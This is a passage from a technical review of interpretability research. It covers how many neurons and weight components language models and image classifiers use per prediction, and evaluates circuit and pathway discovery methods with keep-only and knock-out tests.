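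Silencing does serious damage beyond a certain point. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) zeroed the smallest inputs to the weight matrices in the attention layers and the MLPs. Llama3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.75 to 6.88 with 25% of the inputs zeroed, to 8.34 with 50%, and to 11.62 with 60%. The model's internal states also drifted from those of the intact model.

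Xu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by adding a vector to each layer's activations, the same for every input, and training only these vectors to restore the original outputs. At 60% sparsity, this lowered perplexity from 11.62 to 9.63, undoing about 40% of the increase. As with Li and Janson's optimal ablation, a better constant than zero removed part of the damage, so that part came from a systematic shift, not from lost information about the text. The drift in the internal states shrank much less, from an average distance of 8.69 to 8.21.

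The same team found that the share of neurons active on every token of a text falls exponentially as the text gets longer. The active neurons change from token to token, so a paragraph uses many more neurons than any one of its tokens.

### Splitting a weight matrix into components

A neuron is a convenient unit, but a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, and attention layers have no direct equivalent. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

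W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each weight component UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, it computes the number Vᵀx, which measures how far x points in the direction V, and adds that multiple of the vector U to the output. The researchers call these terms subcomponents and reserve "component" for groups of them. The remainder Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the terms don't cover. There can be more terms than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the decomposition can represent a layer that performs more computations than it has neurons.

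Any matrix has endless decompositions of this form. To choose a useful one, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the components together with a second network that gives each component a causal importance g on each token. An importance of 0 means that the experimenter should be able to weaken or remove the component on that token without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that it has to stay. During training, each component's contribution is multiplied by a mask:

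m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and if g is 0, anything from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0.

This is an attenuation test with zero as the reference value. Multiplying a contribution by m moves it towards zero by a fraction k = 1 − m, which equals (1 − g)(1 − r), so the importance limits how far the test may weaken each component. Ordinary circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once, whereas this test requires the output to be preserved under every combination of full, partial and no removal.

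The training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

- Stochastic reconstruction is the difference between the intact and the masked model's outputs when every r is random.
- Adversarial reconstruction is the same difference when an optimiser picks the values of r that make it as large as possible.
- Importance minimality is the sum of |g|ᵖ over all components, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a simple count of the components with nonzero importance.
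- Frequency minimality multiplies each |g|ᵖ by log₂(1 + the total of |g|ᵖ for that component over the batch). One component that matters on half of all tokens then costs more than two that each matter on a quarter, which discourages merging unrelated jobs.
- The last loss penalises the size of Δ.

Both reconstruction losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when the two are identical.

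### Why random masks are not enough

The effects of removing two opposing components can cancel, as with c and d in the toy network. A test that only removes everything outside the circuit at once would therefore allow a circuit to leave both out. Bushnaq and colleagues want every set that contains the important components to reproduce the output. Removing just one of the two would change the output, so both are important by that standard.

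The requirement also rules out decompositions that look extremely sparse but reveal nothing about the network. For example, a decomposition could have one component for each training example, built to produce the right output on that example alone, and treat all the others as unimportant. This decomposition would fail under random or adversarial masks, which switch on some of the other components and spoil the output.

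Random masks reveal only some of these faults. Suppose 200 components judged unimportant each change a logit by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. With random masks the changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.4. But an adversary that removes only the components that lower the logit raises it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained with random masks alone, an adversary could make the masked model do worse than random guessing.

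But an adversary that can choose r freely for each input is too strict a test. The 200 small contributions might be harmless noise from computations that the network isn't using on this input, and the adversary can exploit them only by tailoring its choices to that input. The researchers therefore made the adversary in their evaluations use the same values of r on every input in a batch, so that it had to find systematic faults. They acknowledge that how much robustness a decomposition needs is still an open question.

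### How many components are active, and at what cost

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into components. They allowed for 38,912 components, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 components had an importance above zero on a given token, which is 2.1% of those in use, or between eight and nine per matrix.

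The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks. Loss is the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, so lower is better. The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
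| Important components, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 or so active components raises perplexity from about 15 to about 19. That is a modest loss for removing 98% of the components, but the original model had reached that perplexity after 12% of its training. Adding back random amounts of the "unimportant" components improves the predictions, so together they clearly contribute. The active 2.1% therefore approximate the model fairly well but do not reproduce its full performance.

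The decomposition is also far from robust. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 when it took 80 and 25.3 when it took 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can move the output further from the original than uniform guessing would.

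The number of components needed for a single prediction depends heavily on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the fewest components that would predict "her" with everything else removed. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. These six form two understandable pathways, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" forward and the other responding to the verb "lost". But when an adversary could switch the other components partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

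A search that included the adversary kept 150 components, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six are enough when they work alone, but they don't suppress the other pathways, which favour different words. The larger set contains much of what suppresses those pathways.

The same pattern appeared when the model had to close an angle bracket, with 14 components in the simple search and 158 in the adversarial one. This example also shows that a keep-only test can miss a part that the intact model needs. Removing the circuit's first attention step from the intact model cut the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same components from the 158-component circuit, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at about 1.

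A narrower set of inputs needs fewer components. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same four-layer model for CSS alone, the code that styles web pages, and left everything that CSS doesn't use in Δ. The decomposition had 1,638 components, with an average of 89.6 active per token and an adversarial KL divergence of 0.45. When they ran the model with only these components, its predictions stayed fairly close to the original model's on CSS but collapsed on English and other programming languages.

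### Redundancy among the inactive components

Adversarial masking is good at detecting components that cancel each other, but it can miss duplicates. Suppose A and B form an OR gate, so either one is enough to produce the output. If A has an importance of 1 and B of 0, the output holds however much the adversary weakens B, because A always stays on. The minimality losses then favour leaving B out. The active components can therefore be sufficient under adversarial masking and still omit half of what an experimenter would have to remove to erase the answer.

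Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for such hidden duplicates. They removed one active component from the full model, and then from a stripped-down model containing only the active components. If an inactive component duplicates it, the removal should do little harm in the full model and more in the stripped-down one. They flagged a component when its removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the stripped-down one.

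The test was checked on a small model with known redundancy. The model was trained to copy a number while each of its two attention layers was randomly disabled 40% of the time, so each layer learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the duplicated components, and the test flagged them.

The test also flagged some components in the CSS decomposition, which is preliminary evidence that the decomposition had missed redundant parts. It found no such sign in a 12-layer model decomposed on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". This second result is weak evidence that no redundant parts were missed, because the test works only for components whose removal barely affects the full model. On the numpy prompt, removals often did more damage in the full model than in the stripped-down one.

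### Why the counts depend on the decomposition

A small example shows how the same matrix can seem to use one component or two. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, has at least these two decompositions:

- One component copies the first number and another copies the second.
- One component reads and writes the direction (1, 1), and another reads and writes the direction (1, −1), each with a factor of ½.

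On the input (1, 1), the first decomposition uses both components and the second uses only one. On the input (1, 0), the first uses only one and the second uses both. Both decompositions describe the matrix exactly, so the matrix alone doesn't determine how many components an input uses.

The number of components also depends on the inputs used for the decomposition. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model on the numpy and pandas prompts alone, they found 77 components. In the decomposition trained on general text, the same two prompts activated 1,708. If two components are always active together in the same proportion on the chosen inputs, a decomposition trained only on those inputs can merge them into one, just as (1, 1) needs only one component in the example above. More varied text would activate them in different proportions, so the decomposition would have to keep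 them separate.

Earlier, Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a version with only random masks to GPT-2 small. They used two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods, and found 96 active components in total. They warn that with so few examples, training can write a new, smaller computation into the unused components in place of the network's own. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time. They also note that an attention layer with no active query or key components still does something, because it attends equally to every position.

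In other methods, the researcher sets the number of components used per input. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tied each weight component to a feature of the activations and trained their decompositions to use an average of 32 components per token. They applied the method to single matrices in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

They also tested how often another language model could spot a text that didn't belong among texts that activate the same component. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for their components and 20% of the time, which is chance, for components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The comparison is by the developers of a competing method, and Bushnaq and colleagues' method needs careful tuning for each new model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the 2.1% would carry over to larger models.

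Counts of active neurons depend less on such choices, because the network's design fixes what a neuron is, but they include a great deal that has nothing to do with the answer. A neuron or weight component can respond strongly to an input and have its effect suppressed in a later layer. It can also support some other part of the output. (In image classifiers, neurons that were originally inactive can even enter a pathway after pruning.)

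Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. At the critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues measured, about 221,000 of them are active on each token. Arora and colleagues could account for most of the same model's choice between a singular and a plural verb with about 200 neurons.

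## Sparse pathways in image classifiers

Some of the first researchers to search systematically for the small part of a network behind a single prediction studied image classifiers. They called this part a pathway, meaning a circuit for one input, and selected it mainly by a keep-only test.

### Searching for the smallest mask

The searches started from what the literature calls the pruning objective. Let x be an image, a the activations it produces, and m a mask, which is a list with a 1 for every component to keep and a 0 for every component to remove. The task is to choose m so as to

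minimise L(f(x), f(x; m ⊙ a)), with at most κ ones in m

Here f(x) is the intact network's output, f(x; m ⊙ a) is its output when the mask multiplies the activations, and L measures the difference between the two. The smallest κ that still gives a close match is the size of the smallest sufficient pathway. There are too many masks to try them all. VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, has about 4,000 channels and so about 2^4,000 possible masks.

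Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced each 0 or 1 with a gate λ, a number that multiplies one channel's output and can vary continuously. Their method, distillation guided routing, looks for the gates that

minimise −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + 0.05 Σ λⱼ, with every λⱼ at least 0

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives to label i and qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term keeps the two sets of probabilities close, and the second pushes gates towards zero. Gradient descent can adjust all the gates at once. For each image the gates start at 1 and change over 30 steps. The method then picks the step with the lowest loss among those that left the top label unchanged, and if there is none, it sets every gate back to 1. The image's true label plays no part, so the method can trace mistakes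 as well as correct answers.

The team ran this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. On average, the pathway contained 13.5% of VGG-16's channels, which later work describes as about 87% sparsity. The paper's supplement gives 22.4% for AlexNet, an older classifier, and 12.0% for the deeper ResNet-50. Two simpler methods removed the channels or weights with the smallest values, 2% at a time, until the label changed. They kept about 89% of VGG-16.

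The pathway preserved only the top label of each prediction, which the selection rule guaranteed. The ranking of the other labels changed slightly, and the correct label was among the top five for 88.5% of images, compared with 90.0% in the full network. The gates could also rise as high as 10, and a pathway that multiplies a channel by even 1.2 is not strictly part of the original network, because the original never produced that signal.

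Wang, Su and colleagues also ran a knock-out test. Zeroing the 1% of pathway channels with the largest gates, about five or six per image, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, so the pathways clearly contained channels that mattered. Removing the whole pathway brought accuracy close to zero, but this is weaker evidence because the team only compared different orders of removal within the pathway and did not test removing random channels instead.

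### How pruning can switch on silent neurons

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, pointed out that a mask can satisfy the pruning objective with neurons that the intact network wasn't using. In the ReLU networks they studied, many neurons output exactly zero on a given image because other neurons suppress them. Removing those other neurons can make them active.

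A network with two neurons shows how a small pathway can reproduce a prediction it didn't contribute to. For one image, neuron p outputs 1. A later neuron q outputs 2 − 3p if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the logit is 2p + q. In the intact network q outputs 0, so p supplies the entire logit of 2. If the experimenter removes p, q rises to 2 and the logit is still 2. The pathways {p} and {q} are equally small and both reproduce the output exactly, but only p contributed to the original prediction.

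To find out how far this could go, Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately perverse greedy algorithm:

1. Score every neuron by its activation times the slope of the response with respect to that activation, ignoring the sign. This estimates how much the response would change if the neuron were removed.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest score that isn't zero.
3. Recalculate all the scores and repeat until few enough neurons are left.

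The algorithm keeps silent neurons, although their score of zero makes them the sensible ones to remove first. As it removes active neurons one after another, some of the silent neurons become active and take over the function of the removed ones.

The team extracted pathways from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons in the greedy pathways were inactive for the same image in the intact network. With distillation guided routing, the figure was about 8% when the gates started at 1, as in the original method. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways overlapped much less with the neurons that had been active.

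The starting point probably matters because gates of 1 leave the network unchanged. A silent channel's gate then has no effect on the output, so only the penalty acts on it, pushing it towards zero. Random gates disrupt the network before the search begins, so some of the silent neurons may be on. Khakzar and colleagues think starting with gates of 1 explains why Wang, Su and colleagues found meaningful pathways even though their objective doesn't guarantee them.

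The 69% comes from an algorithm designed to fail, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary searches go wrong. It does show that a small sub-network can reproduce an output without being the one the intact network used. Counting silent neurons can also miss such cases, because a pathway made up entirely of active neurons could still produce the answer differently from the intact network.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

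Khakzar and colleagues proposed scoring each neuron in the intact network and keeping those above a selection threshold. They tried two scores. The first is the same estimate that the greedy algorithm uses, but calculated only once, before anything has been removed:

c = |a × ∂f/∂a|

Here a is the neuron's activation and ∂f/∂a is the slope of the response. This is a Taylor approximation, which assumes that the response would keep changing at its current rate all the way down to a = 0. The second score uses integrated gradients, which average the slope along the way:

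c = a × (average of ∂f/∂a as the activations rise from zero to their actual values)

They averaged over 50 steps. If all the neurons in a layer are increased together, their scores add up to the difference between the intact response and the response with that layer set to zero. This makes it reasonable to compare scores from different layers, and the team applied one threshold to the whole network.

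Both formulas multiply by a, so a silent neuron always scores zero. The formulas therefore exclude silent neurons from these pathways, so their absence is not an experimental result. Both scores also treat zero as the neutral value, so they can't identify a neuron that affects the prediction by being silent.

In one experiment testing what the pathways encode, the researchers restricted the network to a pathway and generated an image that maximised the response. For a picture of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced recognisable figs with only 2% of the neurons. The pathways from pruning produced something like noise, except those from distillation guided routing with gates that started at 1. These comparisons rely on judging a few generated images by eye.

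The other experiments used the pathways to rank pixels. The team fixed every neuron outside the pathway at its original value and calculated how the response would change with each pixel. Fixing these neurons, instead of setting them to zero, keeps silent neurons from switching on. The team then removed pixels from the photographs, starting with those ranked least important. If the ranking is good, the output should stay almost unchanged until many pixels have been removed. The table's first column of numbers summarises how much the output changed.

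The last two columns come from a stricter test, which removed the pixels ranked most important, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the removed pixels mattered, accuracy should stay low even after retraining. Lower numbers are better in all three columns.

| How pixels were ranked | Least important removed, ImageNet | Retrained, CIFAR-10 | Retrained, Birdsnap |
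|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Pathway, Taylor score | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway, integrated gradients | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM, an established method | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons worked much better than applying the same formula directly to pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that the selected neurons respond to relevant parts of the picture. But the researchers removed pixels from the full network's input, so the experiments don't test whether the pathway alone would produce the same answer, or whether the network would still produce it without the pathway.

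### What contribution scores miss

Contribution scores avoid the silent-neuron problem, but they can miss neurons that the intact network uses. In the example with p and q, the Taylor score is correctly 2 for p and 0 for q. But integrated gradients give p a score of 0 if it is the only neuron in its layer. As p falls to zero, the logit first drops and then recovers as q switches on, so the changes cancel.

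The Taylor score fails when there are two copies of the same signal. Suppose A and B both output 1, and the logit is 4 times their sum but can't exceed 4. A small change in either one doesn't affect the logit, so both get a Taylor score of zero. Integrated gradients work here if A and B are in the same layer. As both rise together from zero, the logit reaches 4 by the halfway point, and each copy gets a score of 2. But if B's signal bypasses A's layer, as it can in a network with skip connections like ResNet-50, it stays at full strength while A's layer rises from zero, so the logit stays at 4 and A gets a score of 0.

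A contribution-based pathway may therefore leave out a redundant component. Real networks do contain such redundancy. In a small language model, for instance, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found prompts where a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing that circuit left much of the prediction's probability intact.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found circuits for visual concepts by multiplying each neuron's activation by its influence on the next layer. Removing the neurons selected this way damaged the relevant predictions much more than removing the same number of the most active neurons, so some neurons respond strongly to an image but hardly affect the prediction. In one removal test, they also held every neuron outside the circuit at its value from the intact network. This prevents inactive neurons from switching on, but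 it also blocks any effect the circuit normally has through neurons outside it.

### From single images to whole classes

These pathway methods are now mainly of historical interest. In later work on vision, researchers more often look for a class circuit, a set of components that serves all images with one label. They also pay more attention to whether the circuit depends on which images were used to find it.

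Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, addressed the dependence of a circuit on the sample of images used to find it. They repeated a circuit search 1,000 times, giving each image a 60% chance of being deleted from the sample in each run, and kept only the channels that the search selected in more than 95% of the runs. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change which channels they keep. In ResNet-101, the best of these circuits used about 34% of the channels and classified 95% of ImageNet images correctly. Without the filtering, the best circuits used 70% of the channels and classified 83% correctly.

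The full network scored only 78%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, it scored 7% and the circuits 94%. The circuits therefore disagree with the network on at least 87% of those images, so they can't be reproducing what it does. They scored so high partly because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The results show that some channels are stable evidence for a class and that others interfere with it, but they don't measure how much of the network its actual predictions need.

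*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this by selecting circuits to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, on images drawn half from the class and half from other classes. The model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang's masks resemble the earlier gates, but each is either on or off, so a circuit can't amplify a component. Zhang also sets removed components to their average value instead of zero.

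When components are removed, normalisation can rescale the few that remain so that they compensate for the missing ones. Zhang also limited this rescaling by never letting a normalisation layer divide by less than it did in the intact run. Without the limit, the circuits' agreement with the model fell from 0.78 to 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The circuits had been selected with the limit in place, so the drop shows how much a circuit's score can depend on how normalisation is handled.

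The average class circuit contained 15.0% of the model's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, and reached an agreement of roughly 0.69, so it did not keep the prediction fully intact. About 2.7% of all nodes appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits, around 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share.

Zhang then tested whether the intact model depends on these nodes. After deleting 70% of the model's weights without retraining, Zhang restored only the deleted weights that connected nodes within one class's circuit. This reversed 93% of the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, the deletion lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in its circuit returned it to 92%.

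This test gives stronger evidence than a keep-only score because the mask search didn't use the pruned model. A circuit made of neurons that only switch on during the search would be unlikely to repair that model. But the restored weights worked alongside everything that survived the pruning, so the test doesn't show that the circuit is sufficient alone or includes every redundant part.

### Edge circuits in vision transformers

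All the methods so far select components. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) selects edges instead, adapting the ACDC method from language models. An edge stays in the circuit if replacing its signal changes the target label's logit difference by more than a chosen threshold. All the attention heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges, which keeps the search manageable.

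The replacement signal for each photograph came from a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Both versions contain the same background, so edges that carry only background information can drop out of the circuit even if the model uses them.

In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the circuits kept less than 10% of the edges and still classified images of the target class almost perfectly. They were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from the best gradient-based method. Like Anani and colleagues' figure, this accuracy is for images of one class, so it isn't directly comparable with Zhang's measure of agreement.

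Żukowska and colleagues also intervened on circuits in the intact model. They used OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text and can easily be misled by a word written on the picture. After finding circuits for this effect, they subtracted the direction associated with the written word from the signals that the circuit's components send. They set the strength of the intervention so that 90% of the successful attacks would fail, so the informative result is how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary images. With large text, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random sets of edges of the same size suppressed the attacks much less, so the circuits contain connections that the model uses to process the written word.

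Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each class, using a different sample of 128 images each time, and the resulting circuits varied. Any two circuits for the same class typically shared 60–80% of the edges found in either. The team interprets the differences as redundancy, with several overlapping sets of edges able to do the same job. That may be right, but the share of common edges rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, so at least some of the variation comes from having too few images.

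## Concept circuits in image classifiers and their logit drops

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) looked for a separate circuit for each visual concept in a single picture, rather than one circuit combining whatever helps to recognise a label such as "scoreboard". For one scoreboard photograph, they found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including circuits for the sky, flags and clock.

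This method starts from neurons that respond unusually strongly to the picture and works forward without using the label's logit, whereas many circuit searches work backwards from the predicted label or look for a mask that preserves it. Removing the circuits this method finds therefore isn't guaranteed to lower the logit much, so a large drop is more informative.

### Growing a circuit from one neuron

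Kwon and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a channel in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. In transformers, they take the outputs of the first linear layer in each MLP. The search for one picture has five steps:

1. Find the root neurons. A neuron qualifies if its activation on this picture is in the top 1% of its activations across the whole dataset.
2. Set one root neuron to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls.
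3. Connect the root to the next-layer neurons that fall by an unusually large amount and also respond to many of the same pictures.
4. Do the same for each newly connected neuron, layer by layer, until there are no more connections.
5. Repeat from step 2 for every other root neuron.

Each root gives one circuit, and merging the circuits gives a larger one for the whole image. The researchers could also accept roots in the top 10%, which would produce more circuits but include concepts less relevant to the image.

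Step 2 produces the Neuron Sensitivity Score. For a target neuron t in the next layer, it is

sensitivity = max(0, aₜ − aₜ′) / Σⱼ max(0, aⱼ − aⱼ′)

where a is an activation in the intact network, a′ is the activation after the source neuron has gone to zero, and the sum covers every neuron j in the next layer. Suppose that layer has four neurons. When the source goes to zero, one falls by 3, another falls by 1, another doesn't change and the last rises by 2. Their scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

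The neuron that rises scores 0 even though the source suppresses it, so the circuits leave out inhibitory connections. The score can also miss a source whose signal another neuron duplicates, because the method removes only one source at a time. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that testing combinations would be more thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra neuron.

A high sensitivity can link neurons that seem to have nothing in common. The Semantic Flow Score is meant to filter out such links. It compares the pictures that activate the source most strongly with those that activate the target most strongly:

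semantic flow = number of top pictures they share / number of the source's top pictures

If two neurons each have ten top pictures and share six of them, the score is 0.6. A target must score at least its layer's average. In an example on the *Granular Concept Circuits* project page, the method keeps a highly sensitive neuron for "Fluffy Hair" and drops another sensitive neuron because its semantic flow is low.

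This filter makes the circuits easier to interpret, but it can remove neurons that matter for the prediction. A neuron that detects a bus by combining wheels and windows may depend heavily on a wheel neuron, even if few of the images that activate one most strongly do the same for the other. The circuits therefore trace a concept through the network and may not include everything that determines the predicted label.

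In the ResNet-50 circuits that Kwon and colleagues show, the same channel often appears in several consecutive blocks. Channel 618, for example, appears in each of the last three blocks. ResNet's skip connections make this likely, because they add a block's input to its output. Setting a channel to zero before a block therefore usually lowers the same channel after it, and the two are likely to respond most strongly to similar images. A chain of three neurons in a circuit may be a single signal counted three times as it passes through the network.

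### How the method sets the sensitivity threshold

The threshold for sensitivity comes from the peak-over-threshold method, which statisticians use to model rare, large values. The standard version first picks a starting level, such as the 95th percentile, and fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above it. It then uses the curve to calculate a final cut-off that a score should exceed only with some small probability. Georgian's *Peaks-Over-Threshold (POT)*, a documentation page for anomaly-detection software, lists the starting level and the probability as separate settings, with defaults of the 95th percentile and 1 in 10,000.

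Kwon and colleagues chose this method because most sensitivity scores are small and a few are very large. It also adapts the threshold to each set of scores, so users don't have to set one by hand for every layer. Users still have to choose a percentile, and Kwon and colleagues recommend one between 90 and 95.

### Do the circuits match recognisable concepts?

To show what a neuron responds to, the researchers display pictures that activate it strongly, cropped to the relevant region. A circuit for a peacock photograph in ResNet-50 starts with broad areas of blue, continues with blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ends with blue patterns on decorative objects. A circuit for a cauliflower picture in a vision transformer follows round shapes from balls and flowers to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. Some circuits appear for pictures with different labels. For example, pictures of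 tanks, minibuses and moving vans share a circuit for wheels.

The team asked 33 people to judge the circuits. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average scores were 3.65 for relevance to the picture, 4.0 for covering diverse concepts and 4.45 for representing several pictures at once. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% preferred the circuits to those from an earlier method that finds concepts for a whole class. These responses are evidence that people can recognise the concepts, but they don't show whether the network needs those concepts for its prediction.

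ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues found circuits in the network's last block, then either set their neurons to zero or doubled their activations. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the schipperke logit considerably. Of the circuits they doubled, one related to schipperkes raised it most. This is only one photograph, but it shows that circuits from the same picture can support different labels. Removing them all together may therefore remove evidence against the answer as well as evidence for it.

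### The knock-out test

In the main test, the team zeroed the neurons in the circuits for 100 random ImageNet images. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random, and the same number chosen from outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit, presumably for the predicted or correct label, since an average over all 1,000 labels would be much lower.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
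|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |
| Average drop | | 8.61 | 2.35 | 1.60 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the entries above them. Kwon and colleagues print 1.74 for the outside neurons, but that is the average drop for random neurons in their supplement's threshold table, so it may be a copying error. They also give a drop of 8.67 for "ResNets", although the two ResNets average 11.02. They label the drops as percentage points, but logits aren't percentages. These mistakes don't affect the main pattern.

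Removing the circuits lowered the logit more than removing random neurons did in every network. The drop was about seven times as large in ResNet-50, four times in VGG-19, three times in ResNet-101 and less than twice in MobileNetV3. Removing neurons outside the circuits lowered the logit slightly less than removing random ones, which is unsurprising because a random selection can include neurons from the circuits.

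If no other logit changed, the drop of 10.76 in ResNet-50 would divide the label's odds by about 47,000. The other logits may have fallen too, but the team didn't report them. It also didn't report accuracy for these four networks, so we can't tell how often the predicted label changed.

The random selections match the circuits in size but probably not in activity. Root neurons are unusually active by definition, while many random neurons in a ReLU network already output zero. Any method that favours active neurons might therefore beat this control. A stricter comparison would use highly active neurons, as Rajaram and colleagues did, or match the size of the disturbance, as Kousar and Zia did.

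Zero may also be a poor replacement value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and suggested that later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Some of the logit drop would then come from removing that constant rather than information about the picture. The random neurons in this test were also set to zero, but if they were less active, they may have supplied smaller constants.

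The researchers also don't make clear whether they removed all the circuits for a picture together or one at a time. They describe removing all the neurons "within each identified circuit", which could mean either. If they removed the circuits together, the result doesn't show that any single concept matters. If they removed them one at a time, removing a typical concept circuit from ResNet-50 would lower the logit by more than 10, so the circuits for a picture would have to overlap heavily or depend on each other.

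### Accuracy in transformers

For transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy because normalisation layers can hide changes in the logits. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly. CLIP-ViT matches pictures with text, as OpenCLIP does, so its prediction was the label whose text was most similar to the picture.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed |
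|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.61 | 58.47 | 77.19 |
| Swin Transformer | 81.92 | 36.92 | 81.34 |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19 | 23.78 | 59.75 |
| Average | 73.57 | 39.72 | 72.76 |

Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points on average, compared with 0.81 points for removing random neurons. A shift shared by every label could explain the logit drops, but not this loss of accuracy. However, ViT-B/32 still classified 58% of the images correctly without the circuits. Either the circuits missed much of what those predictions relied on, or other neurons compensated for the loss.

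In the transformer tests, the team did not include neurons chosen specifically from outside the circuits. The team doesn't say how many images it used, but it must have used more than 100, since accuracy on 100 images would be a whole-number percentage.

KAIST College of Engineering (2025), part of the researchers' university, reports in an article for general readers that switching off a circuit changed the prediction as the circuit's concept disappeared. The transformer results support the claim about predictions. But the knock-out tests measured only logits and accuracy, so they can't confirm that the concept disappeared.

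### Necessity without a test of sufficiency

Kwon and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "faithfulness" and "completeness", but they use these words differently from much of the literature. They define faithfulness as a circuit's ability to do the task on its own, which calls for a keep-only test, but they measure it with a knock-out test. Their results are therefore evidence that the circuits are necessary, not that they are sufficient.

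Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the task. The evidence for completeness here is that removing neurons outside the circuits lowered the logit only slightly. On their conference poster, Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits "capture almost all necessary signal". The experiment can't support such a strong claim, because they removed only as many neurons from outside the circuits as there were inside them.

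For example, the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 that the team analysed have 15,104 output channels. If the circuits for a picture contained 300 of them, the test would remove 300 of the other 14,804, or about 2%, and leave the rest working. Removing all 14,804 could do much more damage, as happened in MambaVision when Kousar and Zia removed many blocks together. In ResNet-101, removing even the limited sample lowered the logit by 2.88, about a quarter of the drop from removing the circuits.

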